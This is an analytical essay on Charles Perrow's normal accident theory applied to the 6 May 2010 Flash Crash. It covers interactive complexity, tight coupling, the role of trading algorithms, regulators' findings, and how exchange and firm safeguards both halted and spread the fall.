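# Charles Perrow's normal accident theory and the 2010 Flash Crash

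## Perrow's theory and the events of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash was a sudden collapse and recovery in the prices of US shares and share-index futures on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main indices were already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then climbed back almost as fast. Some individual shares briefly traded at one cent. Automated trading programs were involved in most parts of the event. Sociologists, computer scientists and risk analysts have since explained it with normal accident theory, the idea that certain technologies will sooner or later produce serious accidents however carefully people run them.

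Charles Perrow (1925–2019), an American sociologist of organisations who taught at Yale University, developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He published it in *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies* (1984), which he revised in 1999.

### Complexity, coupling and accidents

Perrow observed that every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings. Engineers add backups, buffers and alarms, which handle most single failures. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow wrote that the danger comes from two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, that interact in a way no designer or trainer foresaw. Such a combination can get past the safeguards and confuse the operators, and if the system has no slack, it can bring the whole system down. Perrow called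 the result a normal accident, or system accident. A *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course quotes his explanation of the term, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, however often they happen.

A system is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The opposite is a linear system, where one step leads to the next in the expected order and a failure is easy to locate. An assembly line is linear because a stoppage in the middle affects stations near the end in predictable ways. A chemical plant that uses the waste heat of one process to warm an earlier one is complex because a fault in either process can cause a puzzling reading in the other. According to Perrow, complex systems usually have parts that sit close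 together, components that serve several others and can disable them all at once, feedback loops, and instruments that give only indirect information about what is happening inside.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts, so that a failure in one spreads to others before anyone can intervene. The process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers included. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder and improvise. A university, for example, can find a stand-in for an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision the next term.

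A system can have either property without the other. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so engineers may understand what a crack means and still be unable to stop the flood. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Where both properties run high, as Perrow judged they do in nuclear plants, chemical plants and space missions, small failures can combine unpredictably and spread before anyone understands what is happening. These placements were judgments, and Perrow conceded in the 1984 book that nobody had a reliable way to measure either property, which makes it harder to justify adding a new system to the list. In the 2001 article, he nevertheless counted banking and financial systems among the complex and tightly coupled ones, and suggested global financial markets as a recent addition to the world's risky systems.

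Perrow also used the word "accident" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. He divided a system into four levels: parts (a valve, say), units (a steam generator), subsystems (the cooling system that includes the generator) and the whole system (the plant). Damage that stays within a part or a unit is an incident, even if it forces a shutdown. Damage that reaches a subsystem or the whole system, and disrupts its output, is an accident.

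Accidents then differ in how their failures connect. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in a sequence the designers anticipated. In a system accident, several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. Both begin with something breaking, so finding the broken part does not show which kind of accident it was. Perrow set a demanding standard for system accidents. He denied that the Challenger space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill met it, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. He wrote that in the purest case, no one did anything seriously wrong.

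Perrow modelled his theory on the accident at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 two pumps in the secondary cooling system of the plant's second reactor stopped, probably because about a cupful of water had leaked from a seal and produced a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. Pressure rose in the reactor. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. According to the *Book Review*, all four failures took place within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant. Meanwhile the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency injection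 of water, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted. Three of the four failures had happened before, and staff could easily have handled any one of the four on its own.

Perrow doubted that better management would solve the problem, because he thought complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. In a complex system, only the people closest to the machinery can make sense of an odd interaction between small faults, and they need the freedom to act on what they see, so control should be decentralised. Control should be centralised in a tightly coupled system, because there is no time for local experiment, one operator's actions immediately alter everyone else's task, and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. Perrow considered it difficult and perhaps impossible to combine both arrangements in a system that has both properties.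 He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the system less efficient. Where a system could kill hundreds of people at once and nobody could redesign it, he wanted it scaled back or abandoned.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with few serious accidents, are less pessimistic than Perrow. They stress training, learning from experience and a concern for safety at every level. Their studies of aircraft carriers describe crews that keep a strict hierarchy in routine work and defer to whoever knows most when something goes wrong. If that is right, one organisation can switch between centralised and decentralised control, at least when it has time to do so.

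Perrow was equally doubtful about adding safety devices. Each backup or alarm is another part that can fail, and its connections are more for designers to foresee, so it adds to the complexity that makes system accidents possible. At Three Mile Island, one of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system, went further and argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. The record is more mixed, though. The containment building at Three Mile Island held when hydrogen exploded inside it 33 hours into the accident, producing about half the pressure its walls were designed to bear.

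### How an electronic market works

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell a particular share or contract. A limit order sets a price, for instance "buy 500 shares at $20.00 or less", and stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no set price and trades at once against the best order in the book, then the next best, until it is complete. A stop-loss order is inactive until the price falls to a chosen level, then usually becomes a market order to sell.

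Suppose the book holds bids for 500 shares at $20.00, 500 at $19.95 and 200 at $15.00. A market order to sell 300 shares gets $20.00 for each. A market order to sell 1,200 uses up every bid, and its last 200 shares sell for $15.00 each, although nothing about the company has changed. The more orders there are waiting close to the current price, the less a large order moves it. The quantity of these waiting orders is called the depth of the book, and it is a large part of what traders mean by liquidity.

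Much of the depth comes from market makers, firms that quote a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and earn the difference. They aim to resell shares rather than hold them, so a market maker whose holdings grow too large will start selling. One that distrusts the prices on its screens may withdraw. By 2010, much of this market making was done by high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade far faster than humans can react and often hold a position for seconds or less. Firms with a formal duty to quote at all times could meet it even when they did not really want to trade, by posting a "stub quote", such as a bid of a cent or an offer close to $100,000, that nobody expected anyone to accept.

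A large fund that placed a huge sell order all at once would use up the bids in the book and push down the price it received. To avoid this, it can use an execution algorithm, which splits the order into small pieces and sells them over time. In 2010 CME Group, the owner of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, defined a trade algorithm broadly as "any automated order execution methodology". It added that such systems can run without human intervention once started, though close monitoring is desirable. Some of these programs aim for the day's average price, and some slow down or stop when the price moves too far. A simpler kind sells a fixed share of recent trading volume, on the assumption that a busy market can absorb more.

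A simple model shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, *V*, and each contract it sells changes hands *k* times in the next minute as fast traders pass it along. If everyone else trades a steady *B* contracts a minute, the next minute's volume is *B* + 0.09*kV*. Volume settles about 10 per cent above *B* when *k* is 1, and about 80 per cent above when *k* is 5. Once *k* passes about 11, volume never settles, and the program sells faster and faster even though no new buyers have appeared. Real markets are more complicated, but volume can rise while liquidity falls.

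Separate markets are also linked. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and it trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The exchange-traded fund SPY follows the same index but trades like a share, and investors can also buy the 500 shares themselves. The prices of all three should move together. When the E-mini drops below the others, arbitrageurs buy it, simultaneously sell SPY or a basket of the shares, and keep the difference. Their trades keep the prices in line, but also spread a fall in Chicago to the stock exchanges almost at once.

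### The crash, minute by minute

The official account comes from the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Twelve days after the crash they issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They published the final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Other researchers dispute how much blame the staffs put on one large seller, but the chronology in the final findings remains the standard one.

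News of the Greek debt crisis had unsettled traders since the market opened on 6 May, and by 2.30 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5 per cent. Liquidity was thinning too, with waiting buy orders in the E-mini down from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund group, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. It used an execution algorithm set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Only two single-day sell programs in the previous twelve months had been as large. The same group had run one of them, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first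 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the algorithm sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

For the first nine minutes the market absorbed the selling. High-frequency firms bought many of the early contracts and built up a combined net holding of about 3,300. This was close to their limit, since as a group they seldom held more than three or four thousand in either direction. Between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 contracts. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000, a third of the total volume. As volume rose, the execution algorithm sent its orders faster. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, and SPY fell by about the same amount.

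Buyers then became scarce, and high-frequency firms began to buy contracts and resell them to one another, which the staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading in the E-mini, while their combined holding grew by only about 200. Waiting buy orders dropped to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7 per cent to 1,056, its low for the day. By this time the fund group's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, just under half its order.

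At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and more buyers had come in. The price steadied and soon began to rise. The algorithm kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51 p.m.

The worst prices in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. The steep fall had triggered automatic pauses in the trading systems of many firms that normally supplied liquidity in shares, and their staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Some resumed with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, some traded only a few securities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Dealers that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the public exchanges, where few bids were left. Falling prices also triggered stop-loss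 orders, which added to the selling. In some shares and exchange-traded funds the order book was empty, so market orders were filled at the stub quotes. Sellers received a cent or less per share, and some buyers paid as much as $100,000.

Prices like these were rare. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. about 2 billion shares, worth more than $56 billion, changed hands, over 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2.40 price. By about 3 p.m. most securities had returned to sensible levels, and the main indices ended the day about 3 per cent down. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, had taken place at least 60 per cent away from the 2.40 price, many of them from small investors' orders. After the close the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all of these trades as clearly erroneous. Trades below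 the 60 per cent cut-off stood, including those of investors who had sold at half price.

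## Whether the Flash Crash was a normal accident

Anyone who calls the Flash Crash a normal accident makes four claims: that the market was interactively complex, that it was tightly coupled, that the events of 6 May were an accident in Perrow's sense, and that the cause lay in the system rather than in someone who knew the danger and went ahead. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

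### Interactive complexity

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied Perrow's theory to the crash in a 2011 essay in the London Review of Books. He attributed the market's complexity to the connections between exchanges, since he saw nothing very complicated about trading on any one of them. US shares traded on some 50 venues, linked by programs that exploit price differences and by an SEC rule requiring brokers to look for the best price across venues. MacKenzie judged the system to be of "at least moderate complexity", a weaker claim than Perrow made about nuclear plants.

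Software engineers came to a similar view. Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, describe the trading programs as a "coalition of systems". The programs' owners are often competitors, any owner can change a program without telling the others, and nobody designed the whole. They attribute the crash to interactions between separately managed programs, which created conditions that none of the owners had foreseen, rather than to a software bug. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, add that the combined behaviour of trading programs is often unpredictable even though most of them follow instructions written by people.

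Two simple rules can do this, as the earlier model shows when we add buyers who will take only a limited number of contracts. In that model, a fund's program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors trade 10,000 E-mini contracts a minute among themselves and that long-term buyers will take up to 1,000 of the fund's contracts a minute. Suppose also that high-frequency firms buy the fund's contracts first and trade them with one another, so each one changes hands ten times in the minute the fund sells it.

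| Minute | Volume in previous minute | Fund sells | Long-term buyers take | High-frequency firms still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | 19,000 | 1,710 | 1,000 | 710 |
| 3 | 27,100 | 2,439 | 1,000 | 2,149 |
| 4 | 34,390 | 3,095 | 1,000 | 4,244 |

By the fourth minute the fund is selling more than three times as fast as in the first, only because other programs are re-trading the contracts it sold. The high-frequency firms now hold slightly more than real firms were usually willing to hold in 2010, so they start to sell too, and the price has to fall until someone else will buy. The fund's selling rule and the firms' limit on holdings would each be reasonable in a market without the other.

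The 50 venues probably had little to do with the start of the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Flash Crash* that the E-mini trades on a single platform. Fragmentation matters more for what happened afterwards in shares and exchange-traded funds. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the economist Ananth Madhavan's finding that the exchange-traded funds that fell as far as stub quotes had relatively fragmented trading.

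Another, much simpler explanation for the fall in the E-mini is that the fund sold too fast. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used about 400,000 orders in US shares from 2001 to 2005 to estimate how far a sale of a given size should move a market. Their formula predicts a fall of 0.61 per cent for the fund's 75,000 contracts, but the actual fall was 5.12 per cent. The formula does not account for speed, however, and the fund sold about fifteen times faster than the sellers of two earlier orders of similar size. If the temporary effect on price grows in proportion to speed, as it does in one theoretical model they use, the predicted fall is about 9 per cent.

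On that account, the first phase of the crash looks like a component failure accident. One program sold too quickly and the price dropped, for a reason any trader would recognise. The calculation is rough, though, and Kyle and Obizhaeva call this part of their discussion speculative. The fund had also sold fewer than half its contracts when the price reached its low, and some of the selling speed may have come from feedback like that in the example above. Fast selling in Chicago also doesn't explain why shares in sound companies later traded at a cent. The case for interactive complexity is stronger for those trades, because dealers' withdrawals, stop-loss orders and stub quotes combined to produce prices nobody had intended.

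### Tight coupling

MacKenzie's main evidence for tight coupling is a remark about the five-second pause in E-mini trading. Alison Crosthwait of Instinet, an electronic trading firm, wrote on an industry forum that the pause gave people "ample time" to consider their positions. None of the five people who replied disagreed. MacKenzie thought she was right, since prices did steady, but he worried that a system in which five seconds is ample time for a decision has very little slack. A person needs about 140 milliseconds to react to a sudden sound, while a message took about 16 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to the New York Stock Exchange's computers in New Jersey on the fastest fibre-optic route that MacKenzie knew of.

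Johnson and Zhao are less concerned about the speed of the Flash Crash. In *Brave new world*, a review for the UK government, they class it as slow enough for people to take part in, and think someone with a big enough stop button could have halted the selling. People at many firms did press stop, but each could halt only their own firm's trading, and doing so removed bids that other sellers needed. The ability to stop was therefore a weak kind of slack, because using it made matters worse for everyone else.

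*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) raises a more awkward objection by arguing that the links between markets broke down. Arbitrage normally lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in all the linked ones. When it stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that unusually large gaps opened between the prices of the E-mini and SPY seconds before the crash. Gaps also opened between venues trading the same share, for the 31 shares in the S&P 500 that fell hardest. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (Yueshen, INSEAD Knowledge) adds that the shares whose prices separated first were also the first to crash. At the widest point, sellers were offering the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY.

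This is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which the markets were so closely linked that a fall in one dragged down the others. A defender of Perrow can answer that tight coupling means a lack of slack, and that arbitrageurs supply slack by bringing in buyers from other markets, so losing them would leave the E-mini more tightly coupled. That is a fair reading of Perrow, but it changes the argument, because Min and Borch count fast arbitrage between markets as evidence of tight coupling. Both accounts could be right, since arbitrage may have spread the fall from Chicago to New York and then broken down just before prices fell fastest. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as "suggestive", and the stress that caused the crash could also have caused the price gaps.

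Kyle and Obizhaeva offer some support for Perrow from an older crash. In the last week of October 1929, forced sales of shares that investors had bought on credit came to about 1 per cent of US GDP. Relative to GDP, that was roughly four times the sales by automatic programs in the crash of October 1987, yet prices fell 25 per cent in 1929 and 32 per cent in 1987. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that speculators' money in the 1920s sat in separate pools, typically devoted to a single share, so more of it was available when the selling came. Today's investors spread the same capital across hundreds of shares, which is more efficient but may leave less in reserve. However, New York bankers and the New York Federal Reserve intervened in 1929, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of looser links.

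### Whether it was an accident

An accident in Perrow's sense has to disrupt the system's output, and a market's output is the chance to trade at a sensible price. In some shares, as MacKenzie put it, "the market effectively ceased to exist". The disruption lasted minutes and most trades went through at ordinary prices, but it still seems enough to count as an accident because Perrow's definition sets no minimum loss.

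MacKenzie considered the losses modest because trading had largely stopped, and he doubted that the large seller had lost an overwhelming amount. Yueshen later estimated that seller's extra cost at $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the value of its order, which was a serious loss for one fund group but small relative to the US stock market.

Cliff and Northrop (2012) argue in *The Global Financial Markets* that the world was lucky with the timing. If prices had collapsed just before New York closed, there would have been no time for a recovery, and traders in Tokyo and then Europe would have seen an unexplained record fall and sold. One weakness in this scenario is that the E-mini trades almost around the clock, so futures prices could have recovered before Tokyo opened.

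It is harder to say what failed in the Flash Crash than at Three Mile Island, where a seal leaked and a valve stuck. On 6 May most of the trading programs did what their owners had told them to do. Perrow also counted faults in design and procedure as failures, and the crash had several possible ones: a selling program with no price limit, stub quotes that real orders could reach, and automatic pauses that took many firms out of the market at about the same time. But stub quotes had been routine, and people call them a failure mainly because of what happened that afternoon. If ordinary practices can be counted as failures in hindsight, almost any bad day in a market will appear to involve several failures.

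Perrow's "normal" does not refer to frequency, so counting flash crashes cannot show whether they are normal accidents. Min and Borch cite studies by Neil Johnson and colleagues, and by Anton Golub and colleagues, for an estimate of about fourteen small flash crashes every trading day, and treat this as a sign that such events are a normal occurrence. But all fourteen could have simple causes. A normal accident could also happen only once in fifty years and still fit the theory. Nor does the count show whether a crash did any damage beyond one share on one exchange. If it did not, Perrow would probably have called it an incident.

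Another problem with treating the spikes as miniature Flash Crashes is their speed. Price charts look much alike over months, weeks or days, but Johnson and Zhao find that the resemblance stops abruptly at around 600 to 800 milliseconds, near the limit of human reaction. They argue that markets behave in a fundamentally different way below that threshold. The Flash Crash was far slower. They explain the very fast spikes by crowding, in which many firms happen to run similar programs that all act at once. This is closer to a single shared cause than to several small failures interacting.

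A dramatic crash can also have an ordinary cause. On 23 March 2012 the exchange operator BATS Global Markets began selling its own shares to the public. According to Cliff and Northrop, the price fell from $15.25 to about 28 cents in 0.9 seconds. BATS blamed bugs in its own software, which would make the crash a component failure accident. Nanex, a market data firm, disagreed and traced the fall mainly to orders from one or more traders on Nasdaq.

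### The system or a culprit

Perrow wrote little about this kind of market. Min and Borch report that the 1984 edition of *Normal Accidents* does not discuss financial markets, and that the afterword to the 1999 edition gives finance about three pages and mentions "high-speed trading" only in passing. After some sociologists described the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident, Perrow (2010) rejected that description in *The meltdown was not an accident*. He accepted that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but he blamed key people in finance, who knew they were imposing great risks on their firms, their clients and society. Complexity and coupling, he wrote, "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive".

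This adds a condition to the theory. A disaster in a system with both dangerous properties is not a normal accident if people knowingly brought it about. The chapter appeared in July 2010, two months after the Flash Crash. A search found no comment by Perrow on the crash, so others have to work out how his condition applies to it.

The large seller probably meets the looser standard. Its order was big and its instructions were crude, but there is no sign that anyone at the fund group expected a crash, and the group paid for the result. The sale should have moved the price by 0.03 per cent under the conventional rule of thumb that Kyle and Obizhaeva criticise. After the event, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange still argued that such an order was too small or too common to explain the crash. Perrow's stricter standard, which rules out disasters that follow from large and avoidable mistakes, is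 harder to meet. The fund group had handled a comparable sale far more carefully before. Dropping those precautions on a day when traders were nervous looks like an avoidable mistake, although whether it was a large one depends on how much of the crash it caused.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader, on US charges of fraud and market manipulation. Prosecutors alleged that he placed large orders to sell S&P 500 futures that he did not intend to complete, so that other traders would expect the price to fall and sell, and he would profit from the movement. The CFTC alleged that he did this on 6 May 2010 and "directly contributed" to the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, the trade's name for this kind of deception.

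Sarao meant to deceive people, but Perrow's condition is whether a person knew of the great danger to others, and someone can intend to nudge prices for profit without knowing that the market might collapse. It is also doubtful that Sarao's orders mattered much. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the entire order book by the millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. If they are right, we can learn little from Sarao's guilt about whether this was a normal accident.

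In *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, a 2015 article in the magazine *Nautilus*, the risk consultant Chris Clearfield and the academic James Owen Weatherall argue that the search for a culprit is a mistake. They compare the market to a pile of sand. Most grains stay where they land, but occasionally one no bigger than the rest sets off an avalanche, so the explanation must lie in the state of the pile. Similarly, they argue, either the fund's sale or Sarao's orders could have set off the crash, and the competing explanations do not conflict. If one large order or one manipulator could move the market by 5 per cent unaided, such moves would happen far more often.

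Liquidity in the E-mini was already thin when the fund started selling, which is good evidence that the state of the market mattered. But the argument from frequency assumes that the trigger was ordinary, and a sale of that size at that speed was very unusual. The sandpile also matches Perrow's theory imperfectly, because a normal accident needs several failures that combine unexpectedly, while an avalanche needs only one grain and one simple rule. Unless someone can recognise the critical state beforehand, any crash will seem to confirm that the market was in it.

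The trading records give the system explanation firmer support. Kirilenko and colleagues used data on more than 15,000 accounts in the E-mini from 3 to 6 May. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts from trading on the first three days, then measured second by second how the accounts' holdings changed as prices moved. The relationship was the same during the crash as before it, so these firms seem to have followed their usual pattern in a market that could not absorb it. They were still not harmless, because they sold contracts shortly before the pause while slower market makers held on to theirs.

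Regulators and exchanges may be a bigger problem for this premise than Sarao or the fund. Cliff and Northrop report that at least one academic repeatedly warned the SEC about this type of event in the year before the crash, and that Cliff sent the UK government a paper on the danger nine days before it. They say that market participants knew very fast price changes could lead to a crash, and that the US markets resisted proposals for more trading pauses. They call this "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept warning signs because nothing terrible has happened yet. They also call the crash a "normal failure", but it is not clear that it can be both. The more people in charge knew and ignored, the more the Flash Crash resembles Perrow's account of 2008, although a general warning that something might go wrong is weaker than knowledge that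 one's own conduct is dangerous.

### A theory without a systematic test

MacKenzie, who finds Perrow's theory useful, concedes that nobody has tested it very systematically, let alone proved it. A proper test would mean rating markets for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident records, then checking whether those with high ratings had more system accidents. Perrow never had a reliable way to make such ratings.

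Financial markets might be a better place than nuclear plants to test the theory, since there are many of them, they crash fairly often and they keep records to the millisecond. The price gaps that Menkveld tracks could measure coupling, and he already uses a standard statistical alarm to flag them. Researchers would first have to settle whether larger gaps indicate tighter or looser coupling. At present, a supporter of the theory can cite both prices that move together and prices that diverge as evidence of tight coupling, because divergence can be interpreted as lost slack.

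## Safety devices that stopped the crash and safety devices that spread it

The Flash Crash is a useful test of Perrow's doubts about safety devices because several kinds of safeguard operated within minutes of one another. One at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange probably ended the fall in futures prices, while others inside trading firms took buyers out of the share market just as sellers needed them.

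### The five-second pause

The Chicago exchange designed its safeguard to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders. According to *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market* (Vecellio, 2014), the system stops all trading in the E-mini for five seconds if the next trade would move the price more than six index points up or down. Six points was a little under 0.6 per cent of the price at the time. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, so bids can build up while nobody can sell into them.

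Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of the exchange's owner, told a Senate committee that trading reopened at 1056.75 and that the E-mini rose to 1097 within three minutes. The same device paused trading 77 times in 2010 across the group's markets, including eight times in equity products. This is a difficulty for Perrow's theory because the pause was an extra part in a complex system, yet it did no visible harm and supplied slack after the trouble had started.

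Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin question whether the pause caused prices to recover. They found that, from about the time the crash began, reports of some trades in the exchange-traded fund SPY took longer and longer to reach the public record. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, regulations required these reports to be labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. But the labels appeared shortly after the pause, so the timing does not show which explanation is right, and the pause may have helped to clear the backlog. Aldrich and his colleagues call their observations on the delays "preliminary and tenuous".

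The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a share when its price moved too far. Min and Borch report that it did nothing to calm the market. This was probably because sellers could still go to other venues when New York slowed trading in a share, whereas the Chicago pause stopped all E-mini trading at once.

### Safeguards inside trading firms

In the summer of 2010 the SEC sent teams of 20 or more people to interview firms that had traded on 6 May. In his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), the SEC adviser Gregg Berman recalls that the investigators expected to hear about clashes between the exchanges' different rules. Instead, traders told them that prices had moved too fast and that their firms had hit limits on losses, holdings or system capacity. The traders also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They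 couldn't trade on wrong data, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the data were right.

Shares in Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, were down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next. Berman was puzzled that buyers across the whole market did not put up $25 million for them at the 23 per cent discount, since the shares rose by more than a quarter in the following five minutes. He attributed much of the disorder to the timing of many firms' own automatic pauses, which started at different moments and worked in different ways, like a stadium crowd in which half the people stand and block the view of the half who sit.

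Stop-loss orders can do harm even when each is sensible. Suppose the order book holds bids for 100 shares at every ten cents from $20.00 down to $19.60, and three investors have each left a stop-loss order to sell 100 shares, set to trigger at $19.90, $19.80 and $19.70. Someone then sells 200 shares, the first 100 at $20.00 and the rest at $19.90. The sale at $19.90 triggers the first stop-loss order, which sells at $19.80 and triggers the second, which sells at $19.70 and triggers the third, which sells at $19.60. The sale of 200 shares has moved the price as far as a sale of 500 would have without the stop-loss orders. Nobody could have predicted this from the order book, because stop-loss orders stay hidden until they trigger.

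Data checks are harder to assess. Exchanges sell fast direct feeds of their own prices, while a slower public feed combines prices from all of them. High-frequency firms trade on the direct feeds but compare them with the public one to catch errors, according to MacKenzie's 2021 book on high-speed trading, which Min and Borch quote. According to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), New York's public quotes in 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds late or more, for over five minutes from 2.44 p.m. The average delay on the exchange's direct feeds was 0.008 seconds. Min and Borch add that the average public delay for several shares was more than 20 seconds. Many programs stopped trading when they detected that the feeds disagreed.

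The official report concluded that these shutdowns did not play a dominant role. Berman explained that most firms supplying liquidity used the direct feeds, so the public delays were "not really an issue" for them. This does not fully answer MacKenzie's point, because a firm can trade on one feed and still shut down when the other does not match it. But Berman was relying on interviews with the firms that had withdrawn, and most of them did not blame a fault at the exchange, even though it would have been a convenient excuse.

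Min and Borch cite a 2017 version of Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's paper for the view that the data feed delays were a critical part of the crash. The January 2016 draft leaves open whether the late SPY reports caused traders to withdraw or merely resulted from the rush of trading. Settling this would require private information about which feeds each trading program used and what made it stop. The New York delays cannot have started the crash, because the E-mini had already been falling for about three minutes when they began, but they could have worsened the later collapse in individual shares.

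The data checks fit Perrow's argument well. A firm that added one came to depend on a feed it did not trade on, so a fault in that feed could shut the firm down. The loss limits and stop-loss orders fit less well, because Perrow worried about safety devices that break or confuse their operators, and these worked as intended and protected their owners. They caused damage because many of them acted in the same few minutes, which MacKenzie calls "individually prudent, rule-bound behavior" with unruly collective results.

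### Careful firms in an unstable market

High-reliability theory, the main rival to Perrow's pessimism, holds that good organisation can prevent most of the accidents he thought inevitable. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five habits that high-reliability organisations share. Staff look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from the unexpected, and let the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

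These habits may not transfer to finance. Most of the model organisations are public bodies with little competition and no shareholders pressing for profit, and they tend to work at a human pace. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) compares high-frequency trading with aviation, where controllers must schedule traffic because airports have a limited number of runways. A computerised market has no such bottleneck unless someone builds one.

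Min and Borch looked for high-reliability habits in trading firms. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions and studied one London firm, Tyler Capital, in depth. Tyler had about 50 staff and a machine-learning system that traded mainly futures on the Chicago exchange. Min and Borch interviewed 18 people there, visited three times and read internal reports on past incidents.

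One of those incidents began in February 2017, when a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that linked the firm to Chicago. The network provider had placed the cables far apart so that one could back up the other. Tyler's system kept trading because its server was in the exchange's data centre, but staff in London could no longer monitor its orders at full speed. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool from the exchange, judged it inadequate, and pressed the kill switch, which took the firm out of the market. The network came back about twelve hours later. Staff then checked all the firm's orders and later reviewed their response.

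Trading firms routinely press the kill switch when they are losing too much money. Tyler's staff pressed it only because they could no longer see what the system was doing, a kind of caution that high-reliability theorists recommend. Even so, the response took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a fault in trading itself, but they conclude that careful people need automated safeguards as a backup. Tyler had also gone further than most firms and agreed to be named, so its case is better evidence of what a cautious firm can do than of what firms usually do.

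In 2018 Tyler hired an American law firm to run a simulated disaster. Software engineers invented a combination of failures that would set off a market panic, and the lawyers questioned staff as regulators would. The engineers had to relax some of the system's controls to make the disaster possible. That is reassuring about the dangers they could imagine, but Perrow was concerned with combinations nobody imagines, which this kind of exercise cannot rule out.

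Pressing the kill switch was prudent for Tyler, and losing one medium-sized firm did the market no known harm. But if most market makers had relied on the same two cables and followed the same rule, they would all have withdrawn their bids at once. Min and Borch argue that something similar happened on 6 May 2010, and that high-reliability habits can therefore make a market less stable while making each firm safer.

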